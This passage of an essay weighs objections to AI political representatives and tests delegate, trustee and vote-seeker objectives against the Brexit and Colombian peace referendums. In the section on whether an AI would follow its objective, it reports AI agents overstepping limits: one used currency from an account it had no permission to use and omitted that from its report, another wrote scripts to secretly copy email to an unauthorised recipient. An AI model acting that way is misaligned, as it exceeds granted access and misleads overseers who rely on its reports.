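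The people who lose a decision most need reasons to accept it. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (previously titled *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*), Lazar and Manuali (2024) note that everyone understands a majority vote, so people who see that they have lost one have some reason to accept the result. If a language model picks the result, the losers can't inspect how it did so or be sure that nobody interfered. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions, and think AI political representatives seem a bad idea "on first principles". They would rather use the models to improve public debate, for example by moderating online discussions or helping people who struggle with the national language.

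This objection is stronger against an AI that runs a country than against one that holds a single seat. The Commons rejected the assisted dying bill by an open count, which would have been just as open if a machine had cast one of the 286 votes against. The losing side couldn't have seen exactly how the machine reached its decision, but it can't see exactly how an MP reaches one either. But if AI systems held most of the seats, the open count would only record decisions that nobody could inspect.

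The best reply is that someone other than the decision-maker can answer for its decisions. Ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met. In the same way, a party or a named person could act as guarantor for an AI representative, with a post or a large deposit to lose. Albania has not named anyone who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions, so the law would have to require a guarantor. Slater would also make an AI lawmaker explain why it prefers a policy to the alternatives. Not every citizen would have to understand the explanation, as long as some do and can explain it to the others.

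This solves only part of the problem. A guarantor would answer for choosing the system more than for any particular vote, and could tell a constituent little about why the system voted against her. Lazar and Manuali, discussing AI summaries of public consultations, also argue for expecting more of software than of people, because different people's biases tend to cancel out over many cases, while a model that handles all the cases can repeat the same mistake in every one. An AI system with a hundred seats could likewise repeat one mistake across all its votes.

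### Equality

1. Citizens are equals only if those who have power over them are fellow citizens with the same basic standing.
2. An AI representative has power over citizens but is not one of them.
3. It therefore wrongs them, even when its decisions are good.

The opening premise rests on relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members treat one another as moral equals and whose institutions support this. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that democratic institutions are part of this equality as well as a means to it. On this view, even a kind and competent ruler leaves everyone else in an inferior position.

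Lechterman doubts that the objection to unequal political power applies to a machine. Such inequality is insulting because it implies that some people are wiser or worthier than others. The machine is not a person, does not live among its subjects and demands no privileges from them, so its rule need not place any citizen above another. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's version of the ideal as "having no other individual as master". Software is arguably not an individual in that sense, but the people who control it are, so Lechterman's reply succeeds only if nobody can use the machine to rule others.

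Sean Donahue accepts much of the reply but raises a different objection. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, he argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions, do not apply when the ruler is an AI. His own objection is that a people ruled in this way would have too little opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement together. For example, if AI trustees had abolished hanging in 1969, Britain would have had the same law, but the British could hardly have taken credit for it. But most of them opposed abolition when their MPs voted for it, so it's unclear how much credit they can take now.

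Slater objects that a community must authorise its important decisions to govern itself. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking can wrong his employer, even if she would have ordered the same furniture. Similarly, Landru could pass exactly the laws people want and still deprive them of something valuable, because they would not be the ones making those laws. Lechterman describes a related worry, that people would feel alienated from a world their own choices had not shaped. He isn't sure how much this matters, since many people might accept it in return for much less injustice.

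An elected AI is in a better position than Landru here. Slater counts voting for representatives as a form of authorisation, as long as votes are regular and the public knows enough about what it is authorising. An AI representative that faces the voters every five years meets the first condition, which leaves only his demand for explanations. One AI among 650 members also takes little away from a people's record of achievement, though a parliament of only AI systems would take away much more, even if voters had elected them all.

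### Hidden power

1. In a democracy, the people who make the laws must win elections or answer to someone who has.
2. Whoever sets an AI representative's objective and trains it largely decides how it votes.
3. These people do not stand for election.
4. An AI representative therefore lets unelected people make laws.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly argues that if the values built into an AI system coerce its ordinary users, the main coercer is the person or organisation that defined those values, and the AI is only the means. Diella's developers and the designers of personal agents have this kind of power, but the designer of an AI representative would have it over the law.

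The designer's power is hard to avoid because no neutral standard exists to build in. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger, 2026) contrasts political decisions with credit scoring. A bank can train a system on records of which borrowers repaid their loans, but no comparable record shows which past laws were right. Even when nearly everyone wants less crime, somebody has to decide how to measure it and how much liberty to give up for it. People in power may also interfere with the measurements, as politicians in Milan did when they meddled with a dashboard of city data to make the city look good before it hosted the 2015 world's fair.

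König and Wenzelburger also argue that algorithms learn in the wrong way for politics. An algorithm learns how to achieve a goal that someone has already set, whereas democratic politics is how a society finds out what its goals should be. They mention how attitudes to gender roles changed over the last century. An AI representative given its objective in 1926 could have kept voting according to that year's attitudes until somebody rewrote the objective. They would therefore limit algorithms to choosing the means once elected politicians have set the goal. One of their examples is a pilot system the US Food and Drug Administration used to search reports of drugs' side effects.

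The 2020 argument mainly concerns systems that learn from past outcomes. Language models can also discuss what a goal should be and change their answers in response to a good argument. This weakens the claim that machines can only optimise, but it does little to reduce designers' power, because training also affects which arguments change a model's answers.

The strongest reply is to make the AI's objective public and let voters set it. Letting constituents choose a trustee's weights was also the best answer to the charge of paternalism. Wielinga and Buijsman's *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* defends democratic control of AI on grounds that do not depend on whether the public would choose better than developers. Unelected people, such as donors and party managers, influence human representatives too, and voters can't read the instructions that MPs receive from them.

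Even if the public controlled the objective, the training would still be under private control. Voters could debate the objective's weights without affecting a vote like the one on Margaret Thompson's pension, which depended entirely on the model's estimates. To fully answer the hidden-power argument, a public body would have to control or at least inspect the training, which is a much bigger job than writing an objective.

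### Dependence

1. Governments serve people partly because they need their taxes, work and cooperation.
2. As AI systems take over this work, governments will need people less.
3. Governments may therefore stop serving people, even if elections continue.

This argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish explicit influence on a state, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the state can't function without them. They think the implicit kind may matter more. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, they argue, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders.

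AI could weaken each of these ties. Taxes on AI companies' profits could replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace police officers and soldiers, and AI systems could draft and interpret the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to speed this up, because a state that keeps people in these roles may fall behind. They compare the result to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

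Norway is one exception to this comparison. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, although Norway still needs people to do nearly everything else. No country has yet had a government that hardly needs people at all.

An AI in an elected seat would play only a small part in making a state less dependent on its people. The state would still depend on human taxpayers if AI systems held every seat in parliament, and it could automate its economy and army without giving AI any seats. But human members can vote to stop the automation, and they can refuse to go along with a government, as soldiers can. Replacing them would remove one of the last checks on the process, so the argument is much stronger against a parliament of AI systems than against one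 AI member.

Those who want to keep using AI in government propose laws to protect people's influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that legislation can preserve human participation in important decisions when competition would otherwise eliminate it. It also suggests that AI could increase participation by telling people about proposed laws that affect them, though it expresses reservations about AI replacing people entirely. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, and urges governments to introduce it before they lose the incentive. The tax could pay for public services, but a government that depended on it would still get its revenue from AI rather than from its citizens' work. Both remedies also require legislators to act while they still need their voters.

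### Whether the AI would follow its objective

These four arguments would apply even to a system that followed its written objective perfectly. Opponents can also question on technical grounds whether any system would. A trained model's default positions can affect its votes, as the trustee experiment showed, and some recent models have done things that nobody authorised.

In June 2026 an OpenAI research model used test currency from an account it had no permission to use. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model's reasoning raised the question of whether this was ethical, then treated the money as effectively abandoned. Its final report left out where the money came from. The currency had no real value, but OpenAI concluded that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm without getting the owner's permission. An AI representative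 that did this could ignore a limit in its instructions. For example, it might support a bill that lacked an independent check for coercion because it estimated that coercion would be rare.

The cause of such behaviour can be hard to find. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another OpenAI agent, which wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection, but wasn't certain. An AI representative would need some protection against prompt injection, since it would have to read letters and amendments from strangers.

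Neither incident shows how often models depart from their instructions, and both involved agents with far more freedom than a voting system needs. Anthropic also disclosed unintended actions by its models in October 2026, and said they had "minimal real-world impact", according to DT Next's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*. A parliament could prevent most unauthorised actions by limiting an AI member's output to aye, no or abstain. The member could still cast a vote that departed from its objective, and that vote would look the same as any other. Errors may also be found too late to prevent harm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months later. After a delay that long, a bill that passed because of a faulty vote could already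 be law.

### A human who casts the AI's votes

British electoral law already prevents software from holding a seat, but a human candidate can still promise to vote as an AI chooses. The table shows which objections also apply to that arrangement and which would disappear if AI systems became more capable and reliable.

| Objection | Does it rule out a human bound to cast the AI's votes? | Would better systems remove it? |
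|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Partly | Partly |
| Equality | Yes, if the human never refuses | No |
| Hidden power | Yes | No, they would strengthen it |
| Dependence | Yes, to the extent that it applies to seats at all | No, they would strengthen it |
| The AI may not follow its objective | Yes, unless the human can spot and refuse a faulty vote | Yes |

A human who holds the seat and promises to follow the AI can take the blame and lose the seat, which meets part of the demand for answerability. But she can only explain why she made that promise. If she gives her own reasons for each vote, she will eventually disagree with the AI. She will then have to break either her promise to follow it or her word to her constituents that she believes in what she votes for. Better AI systems could give accurate reasons for their votes, but that alone wouldn't make them capable of taking blame.

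The hidden-power argument applies whether the vote is cast by an AI or by a human who has promised to follow it. OpenAI would have had the same power over Cheyenne whether VIC or Victor Miller had been its mayor. An opponent who relies on this argument should therefore object to promises like Miller's as well as to AI candidates. A legislature could require its members to remain free to reject an AI's recommendations, but it couldn't easily stop them from accepting every one.

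Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who "ostensibly" make decisions while relying on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that such an arrangement could spread because teams of humans and AI assistants may outperform people who work alone, even when the teams' work reflects values the people would not have expressed on their own. An MP who lets an AI system choose her votes will have more time for casework and campaigning than a rival who reads the bills herself. She may therefore win more elections, and the practice could spread without any legislature having to approve it.

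Better technology would also make control of the objective more valuable. Whoever writes the objective for an unreliable system only partly controls its votes. If a future system followed its instructions exactly, changing one weight in the objective could change hundreds of votes, so a company or government that wanted those votes would have a strong reason to seek control of the objective.

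## How a divisive referendum would test each objective

On most bills, an AI delegate, a trustee and a vote-seeker would probably vote the same way, so the record would not show which objective a system was following. They are more likely to disagree after a close referendum on a question people care about deeply. Britain's vote on leaving the European Union is a good test case, because MPs had to vote on the result and researchers have estimated what each constituency wanted.

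### How MPs handled conflicting mandates

On 23 June 2016, 51.89% of UK voters chose to leave the EU, on a turnout of 72.21%. The referendum had no legal force, but the government had promised in a leaflet to implement the result. In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not begin the process of leaving without an Act of Parliament. The bill that followed only authorised the government to notify the EU of the UK's intention to leave, but it was the last formal step before that process could start.

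Auel and Umit (2020) report in *Who's the Boss* that about 75% of MPs had voted to remain, and that 37% represented constituencies with a Remain majority. Just under 40% faced conflicting mandates from two of their principals, such as the country and the constituency. Labour and the Conservatives had also each imposed a three-line whip, a party's strictest instruction to its MPs, to vote for the bill.

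MPs resolved these conflicts in different ways, as Humboldt University's *If you were an MP, how would you have voted* illustrates. Chuka Umunna acted as the nation's delegate. His constituency, Streatham, had voted 79% to remain, but he voted for the bill because he thought democrats had to accept the national result. Tulip Siddiq acted as her constituency's delegate and resigned from Labour's front bench so that she could vote against the bill, as her constituents wanted. Kenneth Clarke, the only Conservative to oppose it, acted as a trustee, relying on his own judgment of the national interest. Chris Bryant also acted as a trustee. His constituency, Rhondda, had voted about 60% to leave, but he opposed the bill and told the Commons that his voters might punish him as Bristol had punished Burke.

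The bill passed its final Commons vote by 494 to 122 in February 2017. Auel and Umit studied what led MPs to oppose it using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of one of two outcomes. They analysed 602 MPs, then 214 Labour MPs separately, because the other parties had voted almost entirely as blocs. Official referendum results were available for only 169 constituencies, so they used estimates for the rest.

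MPs responded to constituency opinion, but mostly when it was lopsided. An MP whose constituency had split evenly had a 17% chance of opposing the bill, and this reached 50% only where about 64% of voters had chosen to remain. The effect was strongest in marginal seats. For Labour MPs with the smallest majorities, the chance of opposing the bill rose from 15% in constituencies with a 45% remain vote to 54% in those with a 55% remain vote. In the safest Labour seats, it stayed between 11% and 13% however the constituency had voted. A weighted objective would leave an AI in a safe seat equally free to disregard its constituents' opinion.

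Careers also mattered, since experienced Labour backbenchers were twice as likely to oppose the bill as frontbenchers, who had posts to lose. MPs who had voted in 2015 to hold the referendum were less likely to reject its result. The article's coefficients imply that these MPs had about a 6% chance of rejecting it, compared with about 29% for the others, although the article's text gives its two percentages for the wrong groups.

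Auel and Umit found no sign that MPs in general acted as trustees. Opposition was lower where Brexit threatened more residents' jobs, the reverse of what they expected. This is a weak test, since the job estimates came out in 2018, well after the vote. An MP could also have judged that ignoring the referendum would do more harm than leaving. Hilary Benn, who represented a Remain area of Leeds, warned of a "crisis of confidence in our politics" if Parliament overruled the voters. An AI trustee would have to estimate the size of that harm, and its vote could depend on the estimate.

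### One referendum under every objective

Suppose a country votes 52 to 48 to leave a union, but one constituency votes 60 to 40 to stay. A delegate of the nation would vote to leave, while a delegate of the constituency would vote to stay.

A trustee needs to know how much is at stake for each person. If each leaver gains 2 units of welfare and each stayer loses 3, then for every 100 voters nationally the leavers gain 104 and the stayers lose 144. Leaving lowers total welfare by 40, so the trustee votes to stay. If leavers gain 3 and stayers lose 2, total welfare rises by 60 and it votes to leave. In general, with a gain of $g$ for each leaver and a loss of $l$ for each stayer, leaving benefits the nation only if

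$$52g > 48l$$

so a leaver's gain has to be more than about 0.92 times a stayer's loss. For a trustee that counts only the constituency, it has to be more than 1.5 times as large.

A vote-seeker backs the side that would withdraw more votes if opposed. Suppose 40% of its constituents want to leave and 60% want to stay. If 20% of leavers would stop supporting a representative who opposed them, but only 10% of stayers would, then opposing leave loses 8 percentage points of support (20% of 40) and backing it loses 6 (10% of 60). The vote-seeker therefore backs leave, although most of its constituents want to stay.

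| Objective | What it compares | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate of the nation | 52% leave, 48% stay | Leave |
| Delegate of the constituency | 40% leave, 60% stay | Stay |
| Trustee for the nation, gains of 2 and losses of 3 | Welfare falls by 40 | Stay |
| Trustee for the nation, gains of 3 and losses of 2 | Welfare rises by 60 | Leave |
| Trustee for the constituency, gains of 2 and losses of 3 | Welfare falls by 100 | Stay |
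| Trustee for the constituency, gains of 3 and losses of 2 | Welfare is unchanged | Tie |
| Vote-seeker | Loses 6 points by backing leave, 8 by opposing it | Leave |
| Personal agents of everyone who voted | 52% leave, 48% stay | Leave |

Someone who opposes AI representatives would leave the choice to a human MP, who might follow any of these rules and could be asked to defend that choice.

Defenders of the vote-seeker could say that it takes account of how strongly voters feel, which the delegates miss, because people who would change their vote over an issue probably care about it a great deal. But switching also depends on having another party to support. If every large party backs leaving, a stayer may care just as much as a leaver but have no large party to switch to. The vote-seeker's decision is also sensitive to small changes in the switching rate. If 14% of stayers would switch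 instead of 10%, backing leave loses 8.4 points and the vote-seeker votes to stay.

The public interest includes people who did not vote. On a turnout of 72%, that is 28 of every 100 electors. With gains of 3 and losses of 2, the 72 who voted have a net gain of about 43 units. If each of the other 28 loses 2 units, the total becomes a loss of about 13, and the national trustee votes to stay instead. Personal agents could also vote on behalf of these 28 people. If fewer than about 45% of those agents voted to leave, they would overturn the referendum result. Leavers would then have good reason to object that predictions about non-voters had overridden a majority of actual voters.

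The objectives lead to even more different results when the same kind of system holds every seat. In 2017, 650 delegates of the nation would have passed the withdrawal bill unanimously. Constituency delegates would have passed it by about 410 to 240, since 37% of seats had Remain majorities. Identical national trustees would have all supported it or all opposed it, depending on their estimates, which would not have reflected the country's nearly even split. If human MPs had voted as they did in the referendum, about three-quarters would have opposed the bill.

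### How strongly people felt

In the invented case, a trustee's vote depends on whether stayers lose more than leavers gain, so the trustee's designer would want evidence of how strongly each side felt. Brexit surveys found strong feelings on both sides. According to YouGov, about 35% of people considered remaining a very bad outcome and 31% a very good one, while only 7% called it an acceptable compromise. A survey described in the New Statesman found that only 10% of Remainers preferred staying to their favourite form of leaving by just "a bit". Among Leavers, who often disagreed with one another, 45% preferred one form of leaving to another by "a lot", and 24% disliked some forms so much that they would rather have remained.

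A designer can't turn these answers into 2s and 3s, because one person's "a lot" may be another's "a bit", and people who know a machine will weigh their answers have a reason to exaggerate. The designer could discourage exaggeration by giving everyone the same number of points to divide among many issues, so that someone who put most of theirs on Brexit would have few left for hospitals. The points would show how much Brexit mattered to each person compared with other issues, but not whether it mattered more to one person than to another.

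### What a vote to leave did not decide

A yes-or-no referendum on leaving the European Union can show that most voters want to leave, but not what they want instead. By late 2018 the main options in Britain were to remain, to accept the deal Prime Minister Theresa May had negotiated, or to leave without a deal. The table shows an invented electorate.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
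|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Remain | Deal | No deal |
| 33% | Deal | No deal | Remain |
| 32% | No deal | Remain | Deal |

Some form of leaving is the first choice of 65% of voters, so leave would easily win a referendum. But 67% prefer remaining to the deal, 68% prefer the deal to no deal, and 65% prefer no deal to remaining. Whichever option a delegate supports, there is another that about two-thirds of voters prefer. This is a Condorcet cycle, as in the rent freeze example. *Habermolt*'s method of disregarding the narrowest majority would choose remain, which would be hard to defend just after a vote to leave.

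*What do the people really want* (2016), a London School of Economics blog post, predicted a cycle of this kind a week before the referendum. It argued that after a vote to leave, most people would probably prefer an arrangement like Norway's, outside the EU but inside its single market, to a cleaner break. Yet most would also have preferred remaining to the Norwegian arrangement if offered that choice.

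In the invented electorate, the cycle depends on the 32% who rank the deal last. VoxEU's *Parliamentary Brexit endgame* calls Brexiteers with this ranking "ultra". If the 32% ranked the deal second, it would beat remaining by 65% to 35% and no deal by 68% to 32%, so a delegate could safely support it.

Polls of real voters found no clear cycle. *A diagram for analyzing ordinal voting systems* examines a YouGov survey from November 2018 in which more than 20,000 people ranked the three options. Remain and the deal were almost tied, at 50.1% to 49.9%, and both beat no deal. By June 2019 the deal beat both alternatives, although fewer people ranked it first than before. The deal also beat both in a Deltapoll survey described by LSE (2019).

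However, different ways of counting the same rankings produced different winners. In the June 2019 data, remain won if only first choices counted, while the deal won if second choices earned half a point. Pagel's *The crazy polling of Soft Brexit* reports a survey of more than 5,000 voters that added a fourth option, a softer Brexit inside a customs union, the single market or both. The table shows how this option fared under three counting methods.

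| Method | What happened to softer Brexit | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contests | It narrowly beat remain | Softer Brexit |
| Alternative vote, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices | It went out first | Remain |
| Coombs' method, which eliminates the option most often ranked last | It beat May's deal in the final | Softer Brexit |

An AI delegate would therefore need instructions on how to count these rankings, and those instructions could have decided whether Britain left. AI Steve's 50% threshold would not have selected any of the four options, because none was the first choice of a majority.

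### The indicative votes of 2019

MPs tried to find an alternative after the Commons rejected May's deal, first by 432 votes to 202 in January 2019 and again in March. They took control of the timetable against the government's wishes and held non-binding "indicative votes" to test support for other options. *Twelve Votes for an Exit* (Giuliani, 2021) describes the eight votes held on 27 March and the four on 1 April. All twelve proposals failed. The table gives the votes for and against some of them.

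| Proposal | 27 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Public vote to confirm any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Common Market 2.0 (single market and a customs union) | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| No deal | 160–400 | No vote |

MPs voted on each of these proposals separately, so the defeat of every option does not show a cycle, in which each option loses to another. An MP could reject an acceptable plan in the hope that a favourite would do better. Clarke, who had proposed the customs union, complained that some supporters of a public vote had refused to back his plan although they had nothing against it. His plan would have passed on 1 April if two MPs had switched from no to aye.

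In *What They Don't Want*, Sayer (2019) simulated the head-to-head contests that MPs never held. He used their votes to place them on a scale from the softest to the hardest Brexit, and assumed that each would prefer whichever option was closer. Common Market 2.0 beat every rival on one version of the scale, and the customs union did on another. This suggests that Parliament had a workable compromise, but the method could not have detected a cycle, because preferences based on distance along a single line can't produce one. Some MPs didn't fit on the line. Huw Merriman, for example, voted for both no deal and a public vote. Giuliani needed two dimensions to describe how MPs voted, so a cycle remains possible.

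In an economics paper, Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian proposed a different procedure for breaking the impasse. MPs would vote in rounds, dropping the least popular option each time until two were left. They argue that this works well when voters act strategically. For instance, an MP who favoured a public vote might back a customs union in an early round to keep no deal from winning. Based on Pagel's survey, if everyone voted for their true favourite, the softer Brexit would go out in the first round.

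The designer of an AI representative would therefore have to decide whether it may vote tactically. A constituency delegate that votes honestly could help eliminate the compromise that most of its constituents would accept. Voting tactically could save that compromise, but the delegate's votes would look like a betrayal until the final round.

Instructing the AI to put the country first would not settle how it should vote either. When Bill Cash, a Conservative MP, announced that he would vote against May's deal, he quoted Churchill's advice to put country first, constituency second and party third. Clarke also appealed to the national interest but supported the deal.

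### What it cost MPs to defy their constituents

A vote-seeker has to predict how many people would change their vote over an issue. Giuliani looked for evidence in the December 2019 general election. He used factors such as an MP's party and the constituency's referendum result to predict how the MP would vote on the twelve proposals. He treated the gap between the predicted and actual votes as a measure of non-responsiveness, then compared it with the change in the incumbent party's vote.

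Less responsive MPs did worse. A one-unit gap was associated with a loss of 4.8 percentage points across all parties, but only 1.4 among Conservatives and 2.0 among Labour MPs. The combined figure is probably too high, because it assumes that a constituency's support for leaving affected every party in the same way. In fact, ten extra points of Leave support were associated with a result about 4.3 points better for the Conservatives and 2.5 points worse for Labour.

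A whole unit is also a large gap. If Giuliani scaled his scores in the usual way, a typical MP was about half a unit from the prediction, and at that distance a Conservative would have lost about 0.7 points and a Labour MP about one point.

Hanretty, Mellon and English (2021) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Members of Parliament Are Minimally Accountable for Their Issue Stances (and They Know It)*. The two findings may differ less than they seem to. Researchers can detect a penalty of about one point across hundreds of seats, but it would rarely unseat an MP, since the average majority in Auel and Umit's data was 24 points.

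The Labour rebels' later election results are consistent with a small electoral penalty. Seven Labour MPs defied the country, their constituencies and their party by voting against the withdrawal bill in 2017. Six stood at the general election that June, and all won. Two of the seven, Mary Creagh and Madeleine Moon, lost their seats in 2019, but so did dozens of other Labour MPs, many of whom had backed the bill.

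The effect of compromise also depended on the party. Labour MPs who supported softer forms of Brexit and a wider range of options did better in 2019, while Conservatives who supported them did slightly worse. Two vote-seekers with identical constituents could therefore vote differently because one was Labour and the other Conservative.

These results weaken the case for making re-election an AI's objective. If voters hardly punished individual MPs over Brexit, which dominated British politics for three years, they are unlikely to control how an AI votes on pensions or planning law. An AI that pursued only re-election would still choose whichever option won it more votes, however small the difference. But that difference would reflect its party's reputation more than what its constituents wanted from the bill under debate.

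### Colombia's peace referendum

Colombia's referendum of 2 October 2016 was even closer than the Brexit referendum, but politicians responded to it differently. Voters rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas by 50.2% to 49.8%, on a turnout below 38%. The government then changed the agreement to meet some of its opponents' objections. Congress approved the new version by the end of November, without a second referendum, and the main opposition party refused to take part in the congressional vote.

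A delegate for the whole nation would have had to oppose the original agreement, but the referendum did not cover the revised one, so the delegate would have needed a new poll. The country was so evenly divided that modest concessions could have produced a majority in favour. A delegate for one of the areas that had suffered most from the war might have supported both versions. In Bojayá, where a FARC bomb killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in 2002, about 96% voted for the original agreement.

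A trustee would probably have given great weight to the people who were still in danger, since they had far more at stake than most voters in Bogotá. It would also have had to count the harm to victims who saw lenient sentences for guerrillas as unjust. Personal agents would have more than doubled the number of votes, and the result would have depended mainly on their predictions of how people who stayed at home would have voted.

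Like a vote to leave the EU, a vote against Colombia's agreement did not specify an alternative. The government could bargain over one text until enough legislators supported it. This suggests that after a referendum, an AI representative's ability to draft and negotiate could matter as much as its rule for voting.

### Whether AI politicians would have solved Brexit

*Beware BOTris Johnson*, an OxGadgets blog post published in November 2019 during the election campaign, imagined an AI party with a candidate in every constituency. It concluded that the party's members would have handled Brexit no better than human MPs. The post argued that an AI would have had no precedent to learn from, and that one trained on polls would simply deliver what the majority expected. It also argued that an AI would have had no personal stake in the outcome, and that the losing side would have accused it of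 bias.

The conclusion is right on the question of whether to leave. In the invented case, the objectives disagree even though they all start from the same facts, and computation cannot determine how to weigh a leaver's gain against a stayer's loss. The argument about precedent is weaker, because MPs had no precedent either, and an AI could have used other countries' agreements to estimate the effects on trade, as economists did.

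The post also doesn't separate the decision to leave from the deadlock over how to leave. AI representatives might have helped with the deadlock. If they had exchanged honest rankings of the options, they could have found within minutes the one that beat every other option head to head, provided there was one. Sayer's simulation and the voter surveys suggest that there probably was. Giuliani (2022), in *Indicative votes on Brexit*, similarly thinks that the outcome might have been different if the parties had been more used to compromise.

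But MPs didn't need AI for this. Clarke suggested a single transferable vote, which uses ranked ballots, and Margaret Beckett, who had proposed the public vote, hoped MPs would rank the options in the second round. The House held separate yes-or-no votes instead. AI representatives would also have had to agree on a counting rule, and supporters of remaining and of a softer Brexit could have worked out which rule favoured them. An AI parliament might have ended the deadlock sooner, but it would have given the losing side little more reason to accept the result.

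### A fair trial on past referendums

Barmettler's study of 48 Swiss referendums asked models how they would vote, without giving them anyone to represent. A better trial would give one model each objective in turn. For every referendum, the model would receive the proposal, the polls and forecasts available the day before the vote, and figures for one constituency.

The model must not be able to recall the result from its training. Every current model has been trained on text about Brexit and its aftermath, so researchers should rely mainly on referendums held after the model's training ended. They could add older ones with the names and details changed, but they would have to check that the model couldn't identify them. They should also include obscure and one-sided referendums, because a sample of famous, close ones would show little about ordinary decisions.

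Each objective needs its own measure of success. If researchers scored every system by how often it matched the referendum result, the national delegate would win by definition.

| Objective | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Delegate | How well it predicts constituents' full rankings, including their second choices, in a survey it has not seen |
| Trustee | How well it forecasts effects such as changes in prices and jobs, including for people who did not vote |
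| Vote-seeker | How well it predicts the votes its representative gains or loses at the next election |
| Personal agents | How often citizens endorse their agent's vote after reading the arguments on both sides |

The trustee would be the hardest to score. Economists can measure what happened to British trade after Brexit, but they can only estimate what would have happened if Britain had stayed. Researchers could at least check whether the trustee's forecasts were more accurate than those human experts made at the time.

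They should also give every system invented cases with known answers, such as the constituency that votes 60 to 40 to remain. A constituency delegate that voted to leave in that case would not be following its objective, whatever explanation it gave. They should also check that no system's vote changes when "leave" and "remain" swap places in the question, and that the trustee's vote does change when its gains and losses are reversed.

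Finally, the trial should include people on the losing side. Auel and Umit note that MPs who voted against the country or their constituency were far more likely to speak in the Brexit debates, perhaps because they felt they owed someone an explanation. Researchers could show voters a decision that went against them, with the reasons for it, and tell half of them that an AI made it and half that an MP did. If the first group were much less willing to accept the decision, better reasoning alone would not make an AI representative acceptable.
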